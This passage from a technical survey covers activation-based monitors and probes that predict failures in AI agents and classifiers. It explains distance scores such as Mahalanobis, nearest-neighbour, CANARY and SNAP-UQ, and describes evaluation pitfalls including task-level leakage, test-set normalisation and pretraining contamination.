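Internal activations did little better. For two open models with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, the researchers replayed the recorded tokens and read the hidden state at several layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Linear probes tested on unseen tasks had an average within-task AUROC of 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. The same activations identified the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. When the researchers supplied a feature that encoded the outcome, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that they could find a signal when there was one. For the first model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.554, so a weak early signal remains possible.

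This negative result applies less to later turns and weaker agents, where the signal was stronger. In a third dataset, with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A monitor tested on a weak agent may therefore fail on its more capable successor. The activation tests also covered only linear probes on the first ten turns, and most of the data came from programming.

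A pooled score can still be useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. In replays of recorded runs under fixed token limits, a policy that ranked tasks by estimated difficulty and token use solved up to 3.5 times as many as one that took them in turn. Adding an early-stopping monitor to the ranking policy brought no improvement. In simulations with artificial monitors, stopping runs early helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

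The same question applies to the booking-agent results, which also pool runs over tasks. Naagarajan and Streif leave each trusted run out of its own reference, but they generated their main test set with four random seeds, so the reference may still contain other successful attempts at the same task. A run could then look normal partly because the reference includes those attempts.

### Fault diagnosis on unseen programs

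The gap between random and grouped splits also appears in a setting without agents. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) introduced faults, such as an unsuitable loss function or a wrong layer setting, into 38 programs from Stack Overflow that train neural networks, and recorded 5,542 training runs. The diagnosis used training measurements, including loss and accuracy, rather than activations of a frozen network.

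A logistic regression classified runs into four fault types using their first five epochs. Its balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers per class) was 0.469 when runs were split at random but 0.279 when whole programs were held out. Guessing would give 0.25. The 95% interval for the 0.190 gap is wide (0.053 to 0.258) because there are only 38 programs.

Jahan then tested whether the classifier was recognising programs. The same kind of features identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with under 3% by guessing. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed any link between a run and its fault but preserved how often each fault occurred in the program. On a version with six fault types, accuracy on a random split was 0.41 with shuffled labels, 0.47 with the real ones and 0.17 by guessing. Most of the improvement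 over guessing therefore required no information about the individual run.

More flexible classifiers made the gap larger. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored above 0.65 on random splits with the features of two earlier diagnosis tools, but only 0.32 on unseen programs.

This problem can occur even when the fitting uses no labels. Jahan tested a rule that groups runs by the curvature of the loss in the first epoch, without using labels, and stops the runs in the group with the highest curvature. On the full data, the rule caught 121 of 179 unstable runs with no false alarms. When Jahan held out each program in turn, it still raised no false alarms but caught only 10, because the highest-curvature group was specific to a few programs.

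The most directly relevant result for activation monitors comes from a different task, detecting a large gap between training and validation accuracy. Adding optimiser and activation measurements raised AUROC from 0.874 to 0.897 on random splits but cut it from 0.858 to 0.612 on unseen programs. Of the groups of measurements that Jahan tried removing, activation statistics hurt performance on unseen programs the most. The typical size of a layer's activations differs between programs, so a rule based on it may not transfer. A monitor that reads one frozen network avoids this difference, but the network's activations may still depend on the hospital, camera or task that produced the input.

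### Test data in normalisation and design choices

Many scores depend on a mean and a standard deviation. If the developer computes these from the test set, each case's score depends on the other test cases, including later ones, and on how common failures are. In a test set where 87% of runs fail, the mean is close to a typical failure's value, so the successes look unusual. Jahan and Yang et al. both compute the mean and standard deviation from the training data. In one experiment, Jahan normalised within each program, which reduced program recognition from 62% to 10%. Jahan describes this as a tool for analysis because it uses data from the held-out programs.

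The same problem arises when a developer tries several layers, horizons or thresholds on the test set and reports the best result. Suppose a developer tests 16 probes, one for each combination of four layers and four horizons, and none can predict failure. Each has a true AUROC of 0.50, but if their errors are independent with a standard error of 0.019, the best will score about 0.53 on average. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They also chose each probe's settings using a further split of the fitting data, again with no task in both parts.

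The formal definition of a label-free monitor does not cover choices such as which layer to use. Naagarajan and Streif compared layers by AUROC, which requires failure labels, and they use the final layer, which scored best. If they chose it because of that comparison, labels influenced the monitor even though they were not used to fit it. The risk of inflated results is smaller because the main test used newly generated runs.

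They were stricter about how to score a whole run. Before testing, they chose to use the highest step score, a rule that turned out to be best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. On one set of arithmetic problems, it gave the activation signal an AUROC of 0.631, compared with 0.669 for the wording signal. Using the last step's score would have produced a tie, but they kept the original rule because switching after seeing the results would have favoured their own method.

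### Information from later in the run

Some tests read a run after a fixed fraction of its length, such as 25%. In live use, the final length is unknown, so nobody can tell when a run reaches that point. The number of turns at the checkpoint also reveals the final length, so 10 turns at the 25% mark mean a run of 40. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata. Its AUROC was 0.6297 at the 25% mark and 0.5658 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run available. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.6138. Setting checkpoints by the number of turns or tokens so far avoids the problem.

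Runs that end early drop out of later checkpoints, which can distort comparisons between checkpoints. Only 35,554 of the 80,036 SWE-agent runs were in the comparison at turn 20, so a higher AUROC there could reflect an easier mix of runs. To check, the researchers followed the same 63,657 runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal got stronger. This fixed group is useful for studying a trend, but not for estimating live performance at turn one, when nobody knows which runs will last. To estimate live performance, the developer should include every run still active at the checkpoint and count failures that ended earlier without an alarm as missed.

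A run may also have failed before the prediction is made. Naik and colleagues exclude such runs at each horizon and use only measurements made up to that point. In Jahan's results on unstable training, curvature measurements from the first epoch raised AUROC on unseen programs from 0.918 to 0.977, but in 96% of the unstable runs the loss had already exploded during that epoch. The measurements therefore mostly detect failures that have already happened, which is useful for stopping the run but gives no advance warning.

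A run's length can affect its score even when every reading is available live. If each step of a healthy run has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 39% in a 50-step run and 87% in a 200-step run. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, a monitor that scores each run by its highest step score will therefore appear to detect failure. Yang and colleagues cut all runs to the length of the shortest successful one before computing AUROC. In deployment, the developer would have to set that cut-off from earlier data.

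### Test cases in the extractor's pretraining data

Splitting the data carefully does not help if the frozen network was pretrained on the test cases. Large models learn from text and images from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. If a programming benchmark was built from public repositories, the pretraining data may contain both the problems and their fixes, and freezing the weights preserves whatever the network learned from them.

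Test cases that were in the pretraining data can make a signal look better than it is. Suppose half the test cases were in that data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the new ones. Suppose also that a score detects only whether a case is familiar. Unfamiliar cases make up 89% of the failures and 39% of the successes, so the score has an AUROC of 0.75. In live use, where every case is new, it has an AUROC of 0.50. A distance score could also raise false alarms if familiar cases have distinctive activations and fill the reference set, because ordinary new cases may then look abnormal.

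Pretraining becomes a leak when the test contains more cases familiar to the model than deployment will. Pretraining on similar material is otherwise acceptable, because the model brings the same general knowledge to live cases. A developer who trained the extractor can check for overlap between the training data and the test, and remove whole patients, tasks or programs. With someone else's model, it is safer to test on cases created after its training data ended, or on private records that were never published. Scoring older public cases as well gives a rough measure of how much familiarity contributes, although the scores could also differ because the cases themselves changed over time.

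## Distance from normal activations

The booking-agent monitor scores a step by how far its activations are from those of trusted runs, so it needs no examples of failure. Developers can use the same approach with any frozen network and a reference set of normal cases, but they have to choose among several distance formulas, and the choice can change which cases count as unusual.

### Four formulas

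The simplest summary is the mean mᵢ and standard deviation dᵢ of each of the n coordinates of the activation h. The score is a root-mean-square distance in standard deviations:

z(h) = √[ (1/n) Σ ((hᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ)² ].

Suppose normal activations have two coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations (1, 2). The point (2, 2) is two standard deviations from the mean on the first coordinate and one on the second, so z = √((4 + 1)/2) = 1.58. For comparison, z² averages 1 over the normal cases.

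This score ignores correlation. If the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, (2, −2) is stranger than (2, 2), but z is 1.58 for both. The *Mahalanobis distance*,

M(h) = √[ (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m) ],

uses the covariance matrix C, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. With a correlation of 0.5, M is 2.00 at (2, 2) and 3.06 at (2, −2). With no correlation, M is just z multiplied by √n. The drawback is the amount of data needed. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the developer estimates it from fewer cases than coordinates.

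Both formulas work best when normal activations form a single oval cloud. If they form two clusters, around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), their mean is (0, 0), and a new case at that point gets the lowest possible score even though no normal case is anywhere near it. The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this problem by keeping the stored activations themselves:

N(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored activation to h.

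The fourth formula discards the directions in which normal cases vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions, and the top K of them form the columns of a matrix V. The *residual* is what remains of the activation without them:

r(h) = (I − VVᵀ)(h − m).

In the first example, with uncorrelated coordinates, the main direction is the second coordinate. Removing it from (2, 2) leaves the residual (2, 0), which has length 2. The point (0, 6) has a residual of zero, although it lies three standard deviations from the mean. A developer can use the length of the residual as the score, or apply one of the other formulas to the residual.

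*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to the features of trained image classifiers. The method computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scores an image by its distance from the nearest class. Lee and colleagues justified this on the grounds that a standard classifier's output probabilities have the same mathematical form as those of a model in which every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance. When a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was tested with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for output confidence. Combining several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring raised it to 0.991. In 2022, Sun and colleagues used nearest-neighbour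 distance for the same purpose, and Wang and colleagues' ViM combined the length of the residual with a term computed from the outputs.

The same formulas work on language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens and takes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the mean of the task's training data. A *relative* version then subtracts the answer's distance to a general-purpose corpus. An answer full of rare words may be far from both the training data and the corpus, in which case the subtraction removes much of the distance that is unrelated to the task.

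### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues tested their score on unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated images, not on ordinary mistakes. Many later distance scores also come from *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of spotting inputs that don't come from the training distribution. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the usual tests for this task do not measure failure. Suppose a classifier of ape and bear photographs correctly labels an ape of a breed that was not in its training data. If the test counts the new breed as an outlier, a detector scores higher by rejecting this correct answer, and also by accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

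A one-dimensional example shows that an input farther from normal activations can be less likely to be misclassified. Suppose apes and bears are equally common, and their features have means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An image at 0 is two standard deviations from both means, and the classifier can do no better than chance. An image at 5 is three standard deviations from the nearest mean, but under these assumptions it is almost certainly a bear. Output confidence correctly ranks the first image as more suspicious, while the distance score ranks the second higher.

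Hendrycks and Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that output confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for errors or unfamiliar inputs, and it has been the standard comparison since. They also warned that the probability is a poor guide to the chance of being right, so it is more useful for ranking cases. Jaeger and colleagues later compared methods from four research fields on image classifiers under many kinds of shift, and output confidence performed best overall.

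Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, made a similar comparison with classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used 77 shift conditions: 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths, plus one set of unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) and one of drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones in three of the networks.

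| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.5039 | 0.8218 | 0.8021 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| ViM | 0.7069 | 0.7761 | 0.7538 |

None of the distance scores matches confidence on any of the three networks. On ViT-B/16, plain Mahalanobis distance does worse than guessing, because the network's errors tend to lie closer to normal activations than its correct answers do. The distance scores also rank differently from one network to another, which makes it hard to choose a formula in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason the choice is hard even for detecting unfamiliar inputs: only a few coordinates separate them from normal ones, and which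 coordinates do so depends on unfamiliar data that the developer does not have.

### What distance can add to confidence

A score that ranks errors poorly on its own may still contain information that confidence lacks. Shin and Kim looked for such information in the features passed to the classifier's last layer and used it to build a combined score, CANARY.

ViT-B/16 has 768 such features, and confidence reduces them to one number. For any given image, a small change in the features affects confidence only through its component along one direction, so small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost the same. Those directions could therefore contain extra information about errors, but it doesn't follow that they do.

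Shin and Kim separately varied three parts of a distance score: the method for computing the residual, the distance formula, and the reference group. The reference group was either all training images or only those of the class the network had predicted. When they used the distance score alone on ViT-B/16, the choice of reference group changed AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the residual method and 1.5 for the formula. When they combined the score with confidence, the 5.6-point difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

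They attribute the advantage to information already contained in the confidence score. Training arranges the features so that the final layer can tell the classes apart. An image that lies between two classes is therefore far from the centre of its predicted class and also gets low confidence, so measuring that distance adds little information beyond confidence. It can still help to measure how typical the image is of its predicted class in the directions that do not separate classes.

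The remaining 0.2 points were spread unevenly. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, comparing an image with its predicted class improved on confidence in every network, while comparing it with all classes made the ranking worse on ViT-B/16. The best formula also depended on the network. In ViT-B/16, the residuals within a class are close to Gaussian, and fitting a full covariance matrix to each class performed about the same as nearest neighbours, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.747. In Swin-B, extreme residuals are more common, and nearest neighbours did better, with 0.760 against 0.740. CANARY therefore uses nearest neighbours within the predicted class.

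The method has four steps:

1. Take the training images that the classifier gets right. Compute the mean and the top 512 principal components of their features, and store each image's residual under its class.
2. For a new image, compute the residual and its distance to the 100th-nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
3. Turn this distance into a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Turn confidence into a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a high value again means a normal-looking case.
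4. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. A low S is the warning.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.8, and image A has s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.02. Its confidence is unremarkable, but only 2% of correct validation images lie farther from their class. Its combined score is 0.8 ln 0.60 + 0.2 ln 0.02 = −1.19. Image B, with s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50, scores −0.87. CANARY ranks A as more likely to be an error because its combined score is lower, whereas confidence alone would rank B as more likely.

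One of Shin and Kim's tests suggests that removing principal components matters less than their account implies. They varied the number removed from none to 90% of the feature dimensions, and the combined score's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on the five main networks. If combining with confidence makes the overlapping information harmless, there is little need to remove it first. Removing them does reduce storage, since the residual of ViT-B/16 needs 256 numbers per image instead of 768.

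### How much CANARY improves on confidence

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with confidence on five networks under 77 conditions, which gave 385 comparisons. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of them by excess area under the risk-coverage curve, and in 379 by AUROC. The largest fall in AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were also small on average, and they were largest for the networks whose confidence predicted errors poorly on clean images.

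| Network | Confidence, clean images | Confidence, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images | Weight w on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The largest individual improvements came on natural shifts. On the drawings and renditions, AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 rose from 0.8133 to 0.8413. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, to check that the size of the gains depended on the quality of confidence and not the type of network. The version with less reliable confidence gained 0.42 percentage points, and the other gained 0.08.

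The count of 382 overstates the strength of the evidence, because 375 of the 385 conditions are corrupted versions of the same validation images and so are far from independent. CANARY also takes its percentiles and weight from the clean versions of those images, although tuning a single weight leaves little room for overfitting. And when 95% of the weight is on confidence, the combined ranking cannot easily be much worse than confidence alone. The results on separately collected pictures are better evidence. On ObjectNet, which was not used for tuning, CANARY at least matched confidence for all five networks, with AUROC gains from zero to 0.0174. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, it matched or improved on confidence in 136 of 150 conditions, and the other 14 were close to ties.

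CANARY needs no labels during deployment and none from shifted data, but it is not label-free in Naagarajan and Streif's sense, because fitting it requires training and validation labels. It uses the training labels to find the correctly classified images and group them by class. It uses the validation labels to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. It computes the percentiles from the correct predictions and needs both groups to choose the w that maximises AUROC. Someone who builds an image classifier usually has these labels, but someone running a booking agent may have only a few successful runs.

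The method also cannot detect a confident error when the shifted image looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because both the model's confidence and the residual distance will be normal.

### Distance in a tool-using agent

Naagarajan and Streif used the simplest of the four formulas, with n = 4,096, to monitor an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each step t as z(h_t) and used the highest step score as the run's score.

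Averaging over thousands of coordinates can reveal a change too small to see in any one of them. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, z would vary by only about 0.011 around 1 in normal steps. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate would raise z to √1.09 = 1.044, an increase four times as large as that variation. Real coordinates are correlated, so the effect is weaker, but Naagarajan and Streif found a signal spread over many of them. They trained 18 sparse dictionaries, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features, and no single feature separated failed from successful runs as well as the full distance did. As in CANARY, much of the useful information lay outside the directions in which normal activations vary most.

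The main test had 660 runs on airline and retail tasks. The 64 that succeeded formed the trusted set, and each trusted run was again left out of its own reference. The comparison included the monitor's wording signal, which measures distance between text embeddings (vectors computed from the agent's messages), and signals that use no trained model.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
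|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated tool calls and messages | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual order of tool calls | 0.619 | – | – |
| Text embedding distance | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Naagarajan and Streif planned the comparisons of activation distance with transcript length and text embeddings in advance, and both differences were statistically significant. The text embeddings' low score is partly due to which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs where GPT-4o played the customer, text embeddings scored 0.805 and activation distance 0.781. With an open model as the customer, the text embeddings' score fell to 0.547, while activation distance rose slightly to 0.810.

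Length explains part of the result. A run's score is its maximum over steps, so longer runs tend to score higher, and failed airline runs tend to be longer. After removing the part of each score predictable from transcript length, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.679 and text embeddings 0.543. Activation distance therefore contains some information beyond length, but this adjustment may be too weak, because the number of steps was a better predictor than transcript length. On airline tasks, step count alone came within 0.014 of activation distance's AUROC.

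The monitor may only recognise when an agent gives up, but the wording alone doesn't explain the result, because a search for phrases typical of giving up had an AUROC of 0.594. For a harder test, Naagarajan and Streif pooled runs from several airline and retail datasets and kept only the 73 failures and 62 successes in which no tool had returned an error. Activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624, with a 95% interval of 0.523 to 0.720, and text embeddings had 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5. The monitor is therefore probably slightly better than guessing at detecting failures with no surface sign.

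The two signals differ on some runs. In one, the agent tried to change an order using a made-up order number. The call looked ordinary as text, but the activations were far from normal. In another, the agent handed the customer to a human in its first and only step. The text signal flagged the farewell message, while the activations stayed close to those of trusted runs.

### Wrong answers and supervised probes

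Most failures in the booking tasks come from agents that stop too early. Naagarajan and Streif also tested agents that used a calculator to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or answer questions about financial reports (FinQA). In both, a failure is a wrong answer.

| Task and model | Activation distance | Text embedding distance | Transcript length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
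| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-24B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-32B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| FinQA, Llama-8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FinQA, Mistral-24B | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Activation distance beats text embeddings in six of the seven rows but beats transcript length in only four. It is usually lower here than on the booking tasks, and Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong answer disturbs the activations less than giving up does. The advantage over simple measures appears only in some settings, so a developer has to measure it for their own task (the chapter on testing against real outcomes states this as a general rule).

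A developer with labelled failures could train a probe instead of measuring distance. Naagarajan and Streif tried this on their smaller set of 165 booking runs, with a logistic regression on the average activation of each run. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.842 for activation distance. They attribute the lower score to having only 21 successes, too few to fit a reliable boundary in 4,096 dimensions.

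The comparison is biased towards the distance, however, because its score of 0.842 was computed with each trusted run included in its own reference, while the probe was scored on runs it had not been trained on. Leaving each trusted run out of its own reference lowers the distance's score to 0.781, which is slightly below the probe's, but the difference is well within the uncertainty. The two methods also summarise a run differently, one by averaging over steps and the other by taking the maximum. In this experiment, 144 labelled failures gave the probe no clear advantage over a distance that used none of them, though a larger labelled set could change this.

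Measuring distance required only a few successful runs as a reference. On the same 165 runs, references built from five successful runs gave an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, and those built from three gave 0.803, again with the reference runs included in the scoring. Distance scores also serve as baselines for detecting robot failures, where the aim is to raise the alarm before the task fails.

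### Predicting one layer from the one before

The scores so far compare an activation with what is normal across all inputs. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) compares it with what is normal given the previous layer's activation for the same input. It targets microcontrollers, cheap chips with too little memory for a large reference set or several copies of a network.

A small predictor reads a compressed version of one layer's activation and outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate aᵢ of the next layer. The layer's score is

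e = (1/n) Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²,

which has the same form as z², except that the mean and spread now depend on the input. SNAP-UQ does this at two points in the network, one in the middle and one near the end, and takes a weighted average.

Suppose a coordinate in one layer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the matching coordinate in the next layer is twice as large, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Across all inputs, the second coordinate has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a value of 2 is unremarkable. But if the first coordinate is −1, the predictor outputs −2, and a value of 2 differs from that by eight times the noise's standard deviation. The combination is abnormal even though each value is normal by itself. A Mahalanobis distance on both layers together could also detect this, but it would need a much larger covariance matrix.

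The predictor learns from ordinary inputs by minimising

½ Σ [ ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² + ln σᵢ² ].

The logarithm penalises large values of σᵢ. Without it, the predictor could make every error look small by predicting a huge spread. This step uses no outcome labels. By default, the predictor trains with the classifier and can influence its features. Lamaakal and colleagues also describe a version that blocks this influence, which is closer to adding a monitor to an already frozen network. A final formula, fitted on a small labelled development set, converts the score into an uncertainty between 0 and 1, usually combining it with output confidence.

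They tested SNAP-UQ on handwritten digits (MNIST), spoken commands (SpeechCommands) and CIFAR-10. For separating right from wrong answers on a mix of clean and corrupted inputs, AUROC was as follows:

| Method | MNIST | SpeechCommands | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based baseline | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| G-ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar inputs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
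| SNAP-UQ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the four methods, G-ODIN had the lowest AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 but the highest, 0.95, for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. SNAP-UQ reached 0.94 on the second task, so a method that detects errors well can also detect unfamiliar images well.

Lamaakal and colleagues also ran SNAP-UQ on streams with gradually worsening corruption, and counted an event whenever accuracy over the last 100 inputs fell clearly below its usual range. On the digit stream, SNAP-UQ detected these events with an AUPRC of 0.66 and a median delay of 24 inputs, compared with 0.54 and 42 inputs for the output-based baseline. On the speech stream, it had an AUPRC of 0.65 and a median delay of 41 inputs, compared with 0.52 and 67 inputs for the baseline.

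The monitor adds less than about 2% to the network's arithmetic and a few tens of kilobytes of stored weights. On the smaller of two chips, the CIFAR-10 classifier with SNAP-UQ used 158 kilobytes of storage and took 178 milliseconds per image, while the ensembles did not fit. The output-based baseline took 260 milliseconds. SNAP-UQ's extra arithmetic cannot make the classifier faster, so the difference must come from how the two programs were built.

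The main results do not show how much of the improvement comes from predicting one layer from another, because the uncertainty score also includes output confidence and the main error-detection comparison omits an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the same layers. Comparing the layer-prediction score with Mahalanobis distance, each with and without confidence, would show whether the extra predictor is worth the memory it uses.

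## Probes trained to predict errors

A distance score counts every departure from normal activations as a possible sign of error. A developer who has labelled mistakes can instead train a probe to pick out the departures that go with errors. The labels brought no clear advantage on the booking-agent runs, but that probe had only 21 successes to learn from. Most studies of error probes use question-answering datasets, which supply thousands of answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

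### Fitting a linear probe

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, fitted probes to Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model. Their recipe is typical:

1. **Target.** The model answers each question and a grader compares the answer with a reference. The label y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
2. **Layer and token.** The probe reads one layer near the middle of the network, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer. This gives 2,560 numbers per question.
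3. **Standardisation.** Each coordinate has its mean subtracted and is divided by its standard deviation. Both come from the fitting data.
4. **Fitting.** A logistic regression learns the weights w and the constant b.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity that such a regression minimises:

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²,

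where pᵢ = σ(w · xᵢ + b) is the predicted probability for example i, and xᵢ is its activation (here standardised). A wrong answer adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gave it a 90% chance of being wrong, and 2.30 if the probe gave it 10%. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 2,560 weights and the roughly 420 examples in one of the medical datasets could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. Jafar and colleagues choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation within the fitting data.

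A simpler method needs no optimisation. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean activation for questions the model got right, subtracts the mean for those it got wrong, and scores new questions by their position along that direction. Results were robust with about 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Prediction accuracy was poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

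The choice of target can matter more than the method. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first computed the direction from a question without an answer to the same question with its correct answer. On Gemma-2-2B, this direction picked the right option in only 27.6% of multiple-choice questions, because it mostly encoded the presence of an answer. The direction from wrong answers to correct ones picked the right option in 66.5%. Leaving out borderline cases also makes the task easier. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.890 to 0.953 for three models, but its probes only had to separate questions the model knew from those it missed in all eight attempts.

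Labels play no part once fitting is over. The standardisation can also be folded into the weights, since

w · (h − m)/d + b = v · h + c,

with v = w/d, coordinate by coordinate, and c = b − v · m. Live scoring is then one dot product and one addition.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A high AUROC on held-out questions shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about errors, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change the activations along w and see whether the answers change.

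The probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses information that the answering model does not use. It detects unsupported statements by passing the finished response through a different language model and reading that model's hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.894. The answering model never had these hidden states, so the probe must rely on something in the visible text.

A probe can also pick up trivial cues such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model writes any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the study removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that length predicts linearly. This controls for length but not for other cues to difficulty, which accounted for most of the agent monitors' pooled scores.

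### Removing what confidence already shows

Output confidence is free to anyone who can read activations, so a probe that merely reproduces it adds nothing. CANARY's image features overlapped heavily with confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap in language models, using the loss on each token,

ℓ = −log p(the token that actually came next).

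Fitting the probe takes three steps:

1. On training text, regress ℓ on output confidence and on the activation norm ‖h‖, the length of the activation vector.
2. Subtract the predicted loss from the real one. A positive residual means that the model did worse on this token than its confidence and norm would suggest.
3. Train a linear probe on a frozen layer to predict whether the residual is positive.

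Carmichael then tests the probe on held-out text with a partial rank correlation. Every quantity is replaced by its rank, and

ρ = corr(r_s, r_ℓ), with r_x = x − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀx,

where x is the ranked probe score s or the ranked loss ℓ, and C holds a column of ones and the ranks of confidence and norm. The formula subtracts whatever a linear regression on C can predict from each ranking, then correlates what is left.

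With a single control z, this reduces to

ρ = (r_sℓ − r_sz r_ℓz) / √[(1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_ℓz²)].

Suppose the score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with low confidence. Then the partial correlation controlling for confidence is ρ = (0.50 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.02, so confidence accounts for nearly all of the correlation between the score and the loss. If each had a correlation of only 0.5 with low confidence, ρ would be 0.33.

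| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for confidence and norm removed 44% of the raw correlation on GPT-2. Across 14 models from six families, it removed 60.3% on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. These figures understate how much of the correlation the outputs can explain, because they don't control for the entropy of the output distribution, which also takes almost no extra computation. Adding entropy as a control left Qwen 2.5 7B with less than a sixth of its raw correlation.

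To test whether the final layer contains the same information, Carmichael also trains a small neural network to predict the loss from final-layer activations and adds its prediction to C. On GPT-2, 0.140 of the correlation remains. On Qwen 2.5 7B, making this network up to eight times wider does not reduce the remaining correlation. Some of the middle-layer signal is therefore hard to recover from the final layer, at least with predictors of this kind.

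### The circularity objection

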